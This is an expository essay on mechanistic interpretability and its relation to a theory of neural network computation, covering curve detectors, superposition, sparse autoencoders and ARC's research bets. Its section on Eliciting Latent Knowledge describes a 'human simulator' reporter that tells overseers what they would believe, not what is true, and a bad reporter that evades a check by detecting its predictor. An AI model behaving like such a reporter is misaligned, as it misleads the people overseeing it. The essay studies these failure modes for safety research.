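# Naming what neurons compute and explaining what a network does: how interpretability relates to a complete theory of neural network computation

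## How naming what neurons compute resembles translating a model's concepts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of trained neural networks through their parts. A researcher picks out a piece of a network, works out what it computes, and usually names it in human terms, such as "curve detector" or "running maximum". The field exists because nobody writes the program that a neural network runs. Engineers choose the general layout and a procedure for adjusting the network's numbers, and the procedure finds settings that work. The engineers end up with a system that sorts photographs or predicts text, but no explanation of how it does so.

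Naming what neurons compute is much like translation, because the researcher tries to match states of the network with concepts people already have. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, described an actual translation problem: how to get a model to report what it represents about the world. The two projects overlap a good deal. Neither is the same as having a theory of why the network behaves as it does, though either is easily mistaken for it.

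### Neurons, weights and circuits

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For a network that classifies photographs, the input list holds the brightness of every pixel, and the output list holds a score for each category, "beagle" or "fire engine" for example. In between are layers of neurons. A neuron takes the numbers x₁, x₂, … from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative:

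activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Some networks use a different rule for the last step. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs on a particular input. A positive weight means a high activation in the earlier neuron pushes the later neuron's activation up, and a negative weight means it pushes it down. Activations vary with the input, while weights stay fixed after training. AlexNet, an image classifier, has over 60 million weights according to the science magazine Nautilus, so printing them out wouldn't explain how the network works.

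The training loss measures how far a network's outputs are from the ones its makers want. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges them in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss is an average over examples, so it depends on the input distribution, meaning which inputs turn up and how often. Two networks can have the same loss on one distribution and behave quite differently on inputs from outside it.

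Much of the vocabulary for describing what training produces goes back to March 2020, when a group at OpenAI tried treating single neurons, and even single weights, as worth thousands of hours of study. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) takes most of its examples from InceptionV1, an image classifier. InceptionV1's early layers contain neurons that respond to edges and lines. Slightly later neurons combine these into rough curves, and later ones combine the rough curves into clean ones. Each of these last neurons, called "curve detectors", activates strongly when a curved boundary with a radius of around 60 pixels appears at one particular orientation, and together they cover all orientations. In the next layer, neurons that respond to circles and spirals take their input from the curve detectors.

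This is visible in the weights. A five-by-five grid of weights connects a rough curve detector to a clean one of the same orientation, with one weight for each relative position in the image. The large positive weights lie along an arc, with small negative or zero weights around them, so the clean detector's activation rises when there is a short piece of suitably tilted curve at each point along the arc. Rough detectors of the opposite orientation connect to the clean detector with negative weights.

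A *unit* is whatever part of the network an explanation describes. Here it is a neuron, but it could also be a direction (a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer) or a component of the weights. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve at a certain place and angle. A *circuit* is a set of connected units that together carry out a step of the computation, such as assembling a curve from lines. A *label* is a short description of what a unit computes.

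Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for labelling certain neurons "curve detectors". They generated images from scratch to increase a neuron's activation, and the images contained curves. They looked at the photographs that activated it most, drew artificial curves of varying bend and angle, and rotated photographs until one detector's activation faded and its neighbour's rose. They worked out the algorithm from the weights and checked that later neurons used the result as expected. They also set the weights of a fresh circuit by hand, using only their understanding, and it behaved much like the original. This last test is the hardest to pass by luck. But they did not rule out that some rare second kind of image also activates these neurons, and they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

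From cases like this they drew three claims, which they called speculative: features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, weights connect features into circuits that people can study rigorously, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They compared these to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong. They had only anecdotal evidence for their own third claim, although the companion article *Curve Detectors* reports curve-detecting neurons in every vision model that the group had explored in detail. The same article expresses the larger hope that if every neuron had a meaning and the connections formed meaningful circuits, there would be a way to reverse engineer the whole network.

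Some neurons have several meanings. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no subtle property in common. Olah and colleagues attribute such neurons to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. This makes circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections.

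### The vault and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the translation problem with an imagined building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond with so many sensors and actuators that no person could operate them. An AI system operates them instead. It relies on a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record next. The system tries many action sequences on the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

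A video can look good when the diamond is gone. In the version in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. If the predictor forecasts the resulting video correctly, and for the right reason, then something in its computation must track the tampering. This is what the report means by latent knowledge. One of Christiano and colleagues' informal criteria for knowledge is fairly concrete, though they did not claim to have a formal definition. It requires that the computation contain a feature robustly correlated with the fact in question, and that this correlation cause the model's lower loss.

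To get at this knowledge, one could attach a second output to the predictor, a *reporter*, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People must supply the correct training answers, so they would use only easy scenes, where any tampering is obvious and they are confident of what happened. They would hope that the reporter also answers honestly in scenes they cannot judge.

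To find out how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor works by inference in a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, that lets one calculate how probable each value is given what one has observed. The people who label the scenes have their own Bayes net, with different variables. A person may have a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are messier, but a training method that failed even in this simple case would be hard to rely on.

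Two reporters fit the training data. The *direct translator* computes the person's variables from the predictor's. It searches the points in space for the diamond, finds which of the person's options covers that location, and answers accordingly, so it reports what a person *should* believe given what the predictor represents. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video, predicts what a person *would* believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

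The training set consists of easy scenes in which what people believe is true, so the translator and the simulator give identical answers and have identical loss. Nothing in the loss pushes training towards the translator. A single wrong label favors the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake while the translator is penalized for being right. Otherwise, the two reporters give different answers only when the thief is good enough to fool the people watching, which is the one situation where people wanted a reporter.

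More sensors would help for a while, but a person can receive all of a system's data and still not understand it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of a drone that streams its laser range measurements to a person. The person receives every number that the drone's software receives but can't interpret them, so the shapes of nearby objects remain hidden. Friedl, Ward and colleagues also proved that no training method that gives feedback on behaviour alone can guarantee an honest system, even if every piece of feedback is correct. Such training may still often produce an honest system, but anyone who wants a guarantee must use something besides the answers, and the inside of the network is the obvious candidate.

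### One entry and the whole dictionary

The Alignment Research Center announced the report in *ARC's first technical report*, which located the core difficulty in learning "how to map between" a model's picture of the world and a person's. A neuron label is a small piece of such a mapping, like one entry in a dictionary. It pairs the state of one unit with one human concept; for example, high activation means there is a curve of a particular orientation at a particular spot. The direct translator is the whole dictionary plus the rules for which variables to consult for a given question and how to combine them when one human concept is spread over many variables. Christiano and colleagues describe a translator that is "like a dictionary" and might decide whether there is a diamond in the room by testing whether the 38th and 187th variables of the predictor are equal.

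The two projects work in opposite directions. An interpretability researcher usually starts with a neuron and looks for the matching concept, while someone worried about the diamond starts with the concept and looks for the matching function of the network's state. This affects which gaps matter. The report's goal is only to answer questions that people can already pose and that have unambiguous answers, so its translator can leave most of the predictor untranslated. Someone who hopes to reverse engineer the whole network still has to explain every unlabelled unit.

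Labels like "curve detector" are also much easier to check, because a researcher can see whether the picture contains a curve. Checking for the diamond is harder because, in the scenes that matter, the picture is misleading about what is in the room. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron whose activation is high in every video with a diamond and low in every video without one. The neuron might track the diamond or what a viewer would think about the diamond, and ordinary videos can't distinguish these because the two agree. Collecting more photographs or videos, the standard way to support a label, therefore has the same limitation as the reporter's training set.

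A direct translator, unlike a human simulator, is tied to a particular predictor, as a dictionary is to a particular language. If someone rearranged the predictor's variables, the direct translator would start producing gibberish, while the human simulator, which uses only the actions and the video, would carry on as before. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a suspect interpreter of Chinese by playing a recording in Klingon. If the "translation" is as fluent as ever, the interpreter was making it up. Christiano and colleagues considered training against reporters that work with too many predictors, but found that a bad reporter could get around this by storing a few facts about the predictor it expects, giving nonsense whenever they fail to hold, and simulating a person otherwise.

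In an appendix to the report, Christiano and colleagues ask how complex mechanistic interpretations will need to become and how researchers can decide which ones are correct. They saw only modest difficulty when a single neuron represents the answer. Researchers might pick a "human thinks there is a diamond" neuron by mistake, but its connections to other neurons could reveal the mistake. The problem is harder when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the network's state, and hardest when that function takes more to write down than the predictor itself. In that hardest case, they write, it is easy to "make up" the structure that researchers are looking for.

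If the rule for reading "there is a diamond" off the network can be as long as one likes, it can take the predicted video, ignore everything else in the network, and recognise diamonds by itself. It would give the right answer on every ordinary video, even for a predictor that represented no diamonds at all, because all the knowledge would be in the rule. Such a rule would work like the human simulator, except that a researcher would have built it and called it an interpretation.

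Preferring short rules doesn't reliably select the translator over the human simulator either. It might for a small predictor, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of a person, while the translator only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor. But the predictor can grow while the model of a person stays the same size. If the predictor represents a room as atoms or fields, the translator has to work through several layers of description to answer "how many people are in the room?" At some point that translation becomes longer than a model of the person asking, and a preference for short rules then favors the simulator.

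None of this counts against the curve detectors, because "positive weights along an arc" is a short rule, and the hand-built copy shows that little was hidden in it. The worry grows with the length of the mapping, and in 2021 Christiano and colleagues thought large language models might work partly in ways that have no short explanation. More than one mapping may also fit. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), which also treats the matter as translation, includes a toy model whose "Latin" concepts match the English ones the wrong way round, so that *unum* has to be paired with "zero". Researchers therefore need some standard for choosing among interpretations. Christiano and colleagues remarked that a complete statement of that standard would also provide a plausible solution to their own problem.

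### A correct dictionary that explains nothing

Suppose, though, that all of this went well, and a researcher had a dictionary with every entry correct. Would that explain what the network does? An invented network with two neurons is enough to show that it would not. Its inputs are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, L on the left and R on the right, each between 0 and 1. Its neurons are

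A = max(0, L − R)  and  B = max(0, R − L).

A's label is "brighter on the left, by this much", and B's is "brighter on the right, by this much". These are as good as labels get, because they hold exactly for every input, with no second meaning and no superposition.

We can complete the network in two ways. One version adds the activations to get A + B = |L − R|, the size of the difference, so it responds to any edge. The other subtracts them to get A − B = L − R, so it also shows which side is brighter.

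| L | R | A | B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

The same dictionary is correct for both networks, so it cannot explain why one outputs 0.7 on the second row and the other outputs −0.7. That difference comes from the output weights, which are +1 and +1 in the first network and +1 and −1 in the second. If L and R are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the networks' average outputs also differ, at 1/3 for the first and 0 for the second. One can deduce both averages from the weights and the input distribution without running either network (this is called a mechanistic estimate), but not from the labels alone. If every picture happened to be brighter on the left, the two networks would agree on every input, much as the two reporters agree on every easy scene.

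Labels begin to explain what this network does only when they are read together with its weights, which is what Olah and colleagues meant by studying a circuit. As a test, they proposed that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if the weights change. We can read this network's weights directly, but a real network has far more of them. These include the small weights that Olah and colleagues could not account for, and many small contributions can add up to a large one.

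It is also possible to explain a network's output completely without knowing what the network represents. The algebra that turns A + B into |L − R| doesn't use the words "bright" or "edge". Someone who took L and R for the prices of two shares could follow every step and fully explain the output, yet have no idea what the network represents about a picture. The algebra also doesn't settle whether a large output marks the border of an object or just a shadow on a wall, which is the kind of thing one would want to find out from the network.

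Translating what a model represents and explaining why its computation produces its behaviour are therefore separate goals, and achieving one does not guarantee the other. Christiano and colleagues came close to this distinction in the part of the report on what they called "reasons". Answers about the diamond should be consistent over time. If it is in the room at ten minutes, it is very likely still there at eleven. Both reporters would give consistent answers, the translator because the predictor contains some structure that keeps diamonds where they are, and the simulator largely because simulating a person includes searching for a coherent story. If one could trace why each reporter's answers are consistent, one could tell the reporters apart even when they give the same answers.

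The crudest reason they allowed was "just because", which means running the whole computation on many inputs and seeing that the pattern holds. There would be a better reason if one neuron represented the diamond at ten minutes, another represented it at eleven, and the weight between them were large enough. Even then, the explanation might need further facts, such as the typical distribution of each neuron's activation, and those facts might need verifying too. They thought this was probably the approach that excited them most, but admitted they had no good answer to what a reason is.

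## Deciding what would count as a complete explanation

To tell when a network has been explained, someone first has to specify which behaviour needs explaining, on which inputs, in what vocabulary, and how much error is acceptable. A small classifier shows why these choices matter. Suppose the two-neuron network, which adds its activations to get A + B = |L − R|, outputs "edge" if the total is above 0.5 and "no edge" otherwise. If people see an edge whenever the two pixels differ by more than 0.4, the network misses the faintest edges.

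If L and R are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that they differ by more than d is (1 − d)². So 36% of pictures contain an edge, and the network outputs "edge" on 25%. It misses the edge in the other 11%, so its accuracy is 89%. If the pictures are dim, with both pixels uniform between 0 and 0.5, the pixels can't differ by more than 0.5, so the network never outputs "edge". Only 4% of dim pictures contain an edge, so its accuracy rises to 96% even though it finds none of them. Whether an explanation of the network's behavior on dim pictures has to account for a success or a total failure therefore depends on whether it is meant to explain the network's accuracy or which edges it finds.

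The amount of error we tolerate matters as much. "It always outputs 'no edge'" describes the network perfectly on dim pictures and matches it on 75% of ordinary ones. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) quote Dmitry Vaintrob's koan that we always interpret a neural network at a given scale of precision. They add that we also have to name the metric, since "precision" could mean several things.

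If an explanation's vocabulary can include raw arithmetic of any length, every network already has an explanation. For L = 0.9 and R = 0.2, it would be that A is 0.7, B is 0, the total is 0.7, and 0.7 is above 0.5. Anyone can print such a trace, even for a model with a trillion weights, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it is a formal proof that this input gives this output.

### Four standards for one classifier

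The most familiar standard is reverse engineering, in which a researcher tries to recover something like the source code that nobody wrote. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) breaks the work into steps, beginning with dividing the network into components and then describing what each one does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want the result to be "runnable", meaning pseudocode that one could imagine turning into a working program. For the edge classifier a single line would do:

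answer "edge" if |L − R| > 0.5

This one-line program gives the network's answer on every input. A longer program that computes A and B, adds them and compares the total with 0.5 gives the same answers by following the network's own steps. If neuron A breaks and always outputs 0, a researcher can use the longer program to predict that the network will miss every edge that is brighter on the left, and will output "edge" on 12.5% of pictures instead of 25%. The researcher couldn't predict this from the one-line program, which doesn't include A. The phrase "something like pseudocode" doesn't specify which of these programs a researcher should look for.

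Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, over a specified distribution of inputs. For an explanation to count as mechanistic interpretability, they also require it to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation covers the neural network and leaves out the software around it. If an app ran the edge classifier across a photograph and joined the results into outlines, an explanation of the app wouldn't qualify, and neither would reading the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. An explanation is *ontic* if the entities in it really exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining a pen's fall from a desk by saying that the aether pushed a bottle into it, which fails because there is no aether. An explanation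 that cited the classifier's "taste for contrast" would fail in the same way, unless something in the weights corresponded to the phrase.

A *causal-mechanistic* explanation follows an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, here from the pixels to A and B, then to their sum, then to the threshold. A correlation, such as the network outputting "edge" more often on sunny days, isn't enough, and neither is a purpose, such as finding outlines. They list *falsifiable* without elaborating, but the prediction about a broken A is a good example because an experiment could refute it.

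These conditions determine whether an explanation is of the right kind, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave open what makes one such explanation better than another. The full trace of the arithmetic seems to meet all four conditions, since every number in it exists, each causes the next, and anyone can check them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi sensibly reject the trace as neither concise nor illuminating, but their definition includes no measure of length.

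Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a test for explanations. They separate a network's wiring (which parts feed which) from the function each part computes. A researcher can label a part directly from the wiring diagram, or by describing the function it computes. Both routes must give the same label, a condition mathematicians call *commuting*. Suppose a researcher labels both neurons "brighter on the left" because they sit in matching positions in the diagram. But neuron B computes max(0, R − L), which means "brighter on the right". The two routes give different labels for neuron B, so the explanation fails.

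Agreement alone isn't enough, because the routes also agree if a researcher labels every part "a mathematical function", which explains nothing. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require that someone could rebuild each part's function from its label, to within a chosen tolerance. The label "brighter on the left, by this much" allows this with no error, but "brighter on the left" alone does badly. Someone given only the shorter label might naturally set A to 1/3, its average value when the left pixel is brighter. Doing the same for B makes the rebuilt network's total always 1/3, so it never outputs "edge".

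Among explanations within the tolerance, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the least complex, measured in bits. Their example is a classifier that takes 64 numbers and outputs scores for two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire in the diagram. A diagram with a single block takes 2,096 bits, while one with a bottleneck that feeds both an animal part and a colour part takes 1,824. Removing the unneeded wire from the bottleneck to the colour part reduces the total to 1,744 bits and separates the two mechanisms.

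The result is less neat for the edge classifier when we count bits the same way. The classifier has seven numbers: four weights into the neurons, two weights out of them, and the threshold. Drawn as two layers, it has two boxes and three wires, for a total of 136 bits. Drawn as three separate units, it has three boxes and five wires, for a total of 184 bits, because the split adds a box and two wires but removes no numbers. The two-layer drawing, which takes fewer bits, has no separate A to label.

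Gauderis and colleagues allow for this by adding a further penalty for parts that are hard to describe in human concepts, but that penalty depends on the person. They prove that compressing the diagram always helps if the scoring scheme already ranks networks by how easily people can interpret them. Producing that ranking is the hard part, and it is left to whoever designs the scheme.

In *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an explanation is a text in some formal language from which an algorithm can deduce a quantity, such as a network's average output, at least as accurately as random sampling would estimate it with the same computational effort. No human has to understand the text, which may be as long as the network and just as hard to read. For the edge classifier, the explanation would only need to state that the output depends solely on whether |L −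 R| exceeds 0.5. An algorithm could deduce the 89% and the 96% from that statement, the input distribution and the definition of a true edge, whatever L and R represent.

An explanation could meet this standard by simply containing the answer. A text reading "25%" would let an algorithm output the right frequency of "edge" while explaining nothing about the network. ARC therefore requires a single explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions. For example, we can fix L at a random value c and ask how often the network outputs "edge" as R varies. The network's structure gives the answer |c − 0.5|, which is 20% when L is 0.3 and 40% when L is 0.9, but these answers can't be derived from "25%" alone.

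ARC also doesn't expect a reason for everything. For example, a circuit might take 100 bits, use only the first ten, and happen to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 ways of setting those ten. A complete explanation would state that only ten bits matter, but it would not explain the 49%, which is an accident. The algorithm would have to try all 1,024 cases. In a real network, telling accidents from structure is much harder. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that ARC had no convincing way to allocate an explanation's capacity only to phenomena that matter for performance. A commenter who had since returned to ARC replied that ARC's answers were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting.

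### The bet that every regularity has an explanation

All this assumes that such explanations exist. In August 2026 Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the SmartVault report, returned to ARC as executive director and said its plan rests on two bets. He is more confident in the bet that every computational regularity has a good explanation, meaning that someone who analyses the mechanism can deduce roughly what an experiment would show.

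*Returning to ARC* draws its examples from physics, computer science and number theory. Someone might simulate billiard balls and find that they gather on one side of the table, expect a search algorithm to solve 1% of random puzzles and see it solve 99%, or count how often random numbers are prime. The results are often surprising, but Christiano writes that in essentially every such case, people eventually understood them well enough for their deductions to match the experiment. He says that physicists keep assigning graduate students to an unexplained phenomenon until it makes sense.

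Machine learning has been the exception. Researchers can measure how often the language model GPT-5.6 solves mathematics problems drawn from a simple distribution, but nobody can work out that rate from the model's weights. Christiano thinks neural networks differ from the other cases only in being far more complex, and calls this bet "very likely to be true".

The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the underlying belief the *no-coincidence principle*, which holds that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. As the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* recounts, Gowers asked why mathematicians are confident of some statements they haven't proved, such as that every digit appears equally often in π. It would be an outrageous coincidence if 3 made up 11% of the digits, and there is no sign of any reason why it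 would.

The principle covers only outrageous coincidences because anyone who checks a thousand patterns, each with a 1% chance of holding, should expect about ten to hold for no reason. The reason also needn't be a proof. Some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, so the principle can't promise a short one every time. ARC's example is Chebyshev's bias, the observation that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians had a good idea why long before they had a proof, and the proof that ARC mentions assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

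To turn the principle into something one could prove or refute, ARC needed a setting where it could quantify "outrageous". It chose *reversible circuits*, arrangements of logic gates that shuffle strings of bits so that no two inputs give the same output. About a million 30-bit strings (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If a circuit shuffled all 30-bit strings at random, each of these would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of becoming another string that ends in ten zeros. One would expect around 1,024 such cases, and the chance of having none would be roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴. Some circuits do have none, and their structure can explain why. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

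ARC's *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that every circuit with this property has a reason that a computer can check. There should be one fast checking program that takes a circuit together with a short string of advice. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept, and for 99% of random circuits no advice does. ("Fast" and "short" mean that the time and the length grow only polynomially with the circuit.)

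With 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which few computer scientists believe. NP = coNP is roughly the claim that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. The remaining 1% leaves room for arguments that are convincing without being proofs. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself.

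ARC was trying to exclude checks that confirm a pattern without explaining it, which an earlier attempt had allowed. That attempt concerned circuits that output 1 on every input, and a checking program could test those by running a few random inputs, without any advice. Even the reversible version is a long way from neural networks, because it covers one property of one kind of circuit, and ARC concedes that the advice might not describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense. A refutation might still matter a good deal, since ARC writes that it could then lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction.

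### The bet that finding the explanation is affordable

An explanation could exist but be too hard to find. ARC's riskier bet is that explaining a regularity takes little more work than discovering it. Christiano is hopeful because people doing mathematics with pen and paper have found thousands of surprising patterns and have reliably explained them with the same tools. Gradient descent finds far more complicated regularities, and ARC hopes that, suitably set up, it could also find their explanations. Christiano puts the chance of this at "less than 50-50".

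ARC has a more exact version, which it calls "train and explain". For any training procedure, there should be an explaining procedure that takes at most a constant multiple as long as training. It would run alongside training and build up the explanation as structure forms in the network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the practical plan as monitoring training, detecting structure as it appears, and converting it into advice for the algorithm that estimates the network's behaviour.

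The history of mathematics is encouraging but not very strong evidence for this, because mathematicians choose what to work on partly by whether they expect to understand it, while gradient descent doesn't select for what people can understand. Even Chebyshev's bias took far more work to explain than to find: Chebyshev noticed it in 1853, and the conditional proof dates from 1994.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extending the methods to models trained on real-world data, and answering questions about behaviour that researchers can't answer by sampling. If the bet fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

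A complete explanation would let us predict a network's behaviour on a new input distribution. Someone who knows why a model's answers are accurate in training can work out when they will stop being accurate, just as anyone who knows the edge classifier's threshold can tell that it will find nothing in dim pictures.

### How the mechanism got there

All four standards take the trained network as given. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory should also explain how training produced it. They call the theory they expect *learning mechanics*, and they want it to start from the basic equations of training and make quantitative predictions that experiments can check. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Biologists understand organisms through evolution, and researchers may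 likewise best understand a network's mechanisms through the training that formed them.

In the edge classifier, we can double the weights into neuron A and halve the weight out of it without changing the network's outputs, a feature that none of the four standards would lead anyone to ask about. Many settings of the weights therefore produce the same outputs, but training can't reach all of them from a given starting point. Simon and colleagues describe a family of conservation laws that follow from this kind of freedom. Under idealised training in infinitely small steps, the sum of the squares of the incoming weights minus the square of the outgoing weight stays constant for each neuron like A.

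For A this is 1² + (−1)² − 1² = 1. If training starts with tiny weights, the value starts near 0 and stays there, so training can't reach the network described above. It could only reach a balanced version, with incoming weights of about 0.84 and −0.84 and an outgoing weight of about 1.19, which classifies every picture in the same way. Real training takes larger steps on random batches of data, so the law holds only approximately.

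This matters to someone who wants to know whether another training run would produce the same mechanism, or why researchers should expect to find tidy mechanisms at all, though it isn't needed to deduce the 89%. Interpretability relies on working assumptions, for instance that features correspond to directions, that circuits occupy identifiable parts of a network, and that each feature is active on only a few inputs. Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of training will show when these assumptions hold.

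Learning mechanics would be incomplete in a different way, because it mostly aims at coarse statistics and deliberately leaves out detail. Simon and colleagues also expect it to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They remark that nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats given the pixels, which is why people invented deep learning. This is also a reason to doubt that every network can be reverse engineered into a short program.

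### Explanations for different purposes

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) adopt a common account of mechanisms from the philosophy of science. A mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce some phenomenon, and explaining the phenomenon means showing how it arises from them. Such an explanation is useful partly because it shows how to change the result. On this account, researchers can't identify a mechanism by looking only inside a network, because what a part does depends on what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole.

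Williams and colleagues argue that a network has no single correct set of parts. A biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as a simple event in a larger mechanism, or explain the firing itself by describing how ion channels open and close. Both are mechanisms, and neither is more real than the other. They conclude that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, which will vary with their goals.

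Whether an explanation of the edge classifier is complete depends on what someone needs it for. The one-line program, which compares |L − R| with 0.5, is a complete explanation for someone who wants the classifier to catch fainter edges, because they can simply lower the threshold to 0.4. It is useless to someone repairing a copy with a dead neuron, who needs to know about A and B.

The choice of parts can still be judged on evidence. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, want researchers to say precisely what they are explaining, then treat the choice of neurons, circuits or something larger as a hypothesis that evidence can count against. They cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components implementing it changed. An explanation in terms of the algorithm would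 have remained accurate after one in terms of those particular components had gone out of date.

Purpose also affects when it is reasonable to stop explaining a network. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving particular safety problems directly. A team with that aim can leave most of a network unexplained. ARC wants to estimate how often a model will fail catastrophically, including through failures too rare to appear in any test, so even a small unexplained part of the network could matter.

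## Choosing the units and writing labels for them

Neurons are the obvious units to start with, for a mathematical reason as well as a practical one. If someone mixed a layer's numbers together, they could usually adjust the next set of weights to undo the mixing and get the same results. But mixing the totals before the step that turns negative ones into zero changes the result, because that step acts on each neuron separately. Training is therefore more likely to line features up with neurons than with the individual numbers at points where no such step occurs.

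Researchers disagree about how well features match individual neurons, and the debate became much more active in the autumn of 2026. For years, a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars served as evidence that features often don't match individual neurons.

### Three features in two numbers

Suppose a network has to store three features but has only two numbers to store them in. Call the features' strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, with 0 meaning that a feature is absent. Each feature can have its own direction in the plane, at 120° to the other two:

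d₁ = (1, 0),  d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the sum h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃. To read a feature back, a later neuron multiplies h by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A direction multiplied by itself in this way gives 1, and any two different directions give cos 120° = −0.5. The neuron that reads feature 1 therefore outputs

max(0, x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃)

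The terms in x₂ and x₃ are *interference*, and how much harm they do depends on how many features are present at once.

| Features present, at strength 1 | Stored numbers | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the interference is negative, so setting negative values to zero removes it and every reading is exact. When two are present, both are read at half strength. When all three are present, the stored numbers cancel, and the result is the same as when no features are present.

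Suppose each feature is present independently with probability p. Exactly two are present with probability 3p²(1 − p), and the squared errors add up to 0.5. All three are present with probability p³, and the squared errors add up to 3. The expected error is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to store two features perfectly and always guess the average value p for the third, which gives an expected error of p(1 − p). Sharing is better whenever p is below 1/3. If each feature is present 1% of the time, the expected error from sharing is about 1/65 as large.

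This is superposition, and it helps only when features are rare. As a side effect, it gives units several meanings. If the two stored numbers are the activations of two neurons, and these activations can be negative, as they can in many current language models, then the first neuron's activation rises with feature 1 and falls with features 2 and 3, while the second neuron's rises with feature 2 and falls with feature 3. Researchers call a neuron with several unrelated meanings *polysemantic*.

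A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways polysemanticity can arise. In the simplest, two neurons represent two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Two neurons provide enough dimensions for both features, and the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Yet both neurons respond to both features. The other two ways involve features that don't correspond to directions, and representations that don't break up into separate features.

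### Learning a dictionary from the activations

If features share neurons, one can try to recover their directions and use those as units instead. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. A researcher runs the model on a large amount of text and saves the activations x at one layer. The autoencoder computes a strength for each item on its list,

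f = max(0, Wx + c)

and builds a copy of the activations from those strengths,

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

where each d is the direction that belongs to one item. Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises a bad copy. The second penalises large strengths, which in practice leaves most of them at zero, and λ sets their relative weight. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. The list of directions is called the *dictionary*, and it typically has several times as many entries as the layer has numbers. Researchers then collect the texts on which each entry is strongest and use them to label it, as they would for a neuron.

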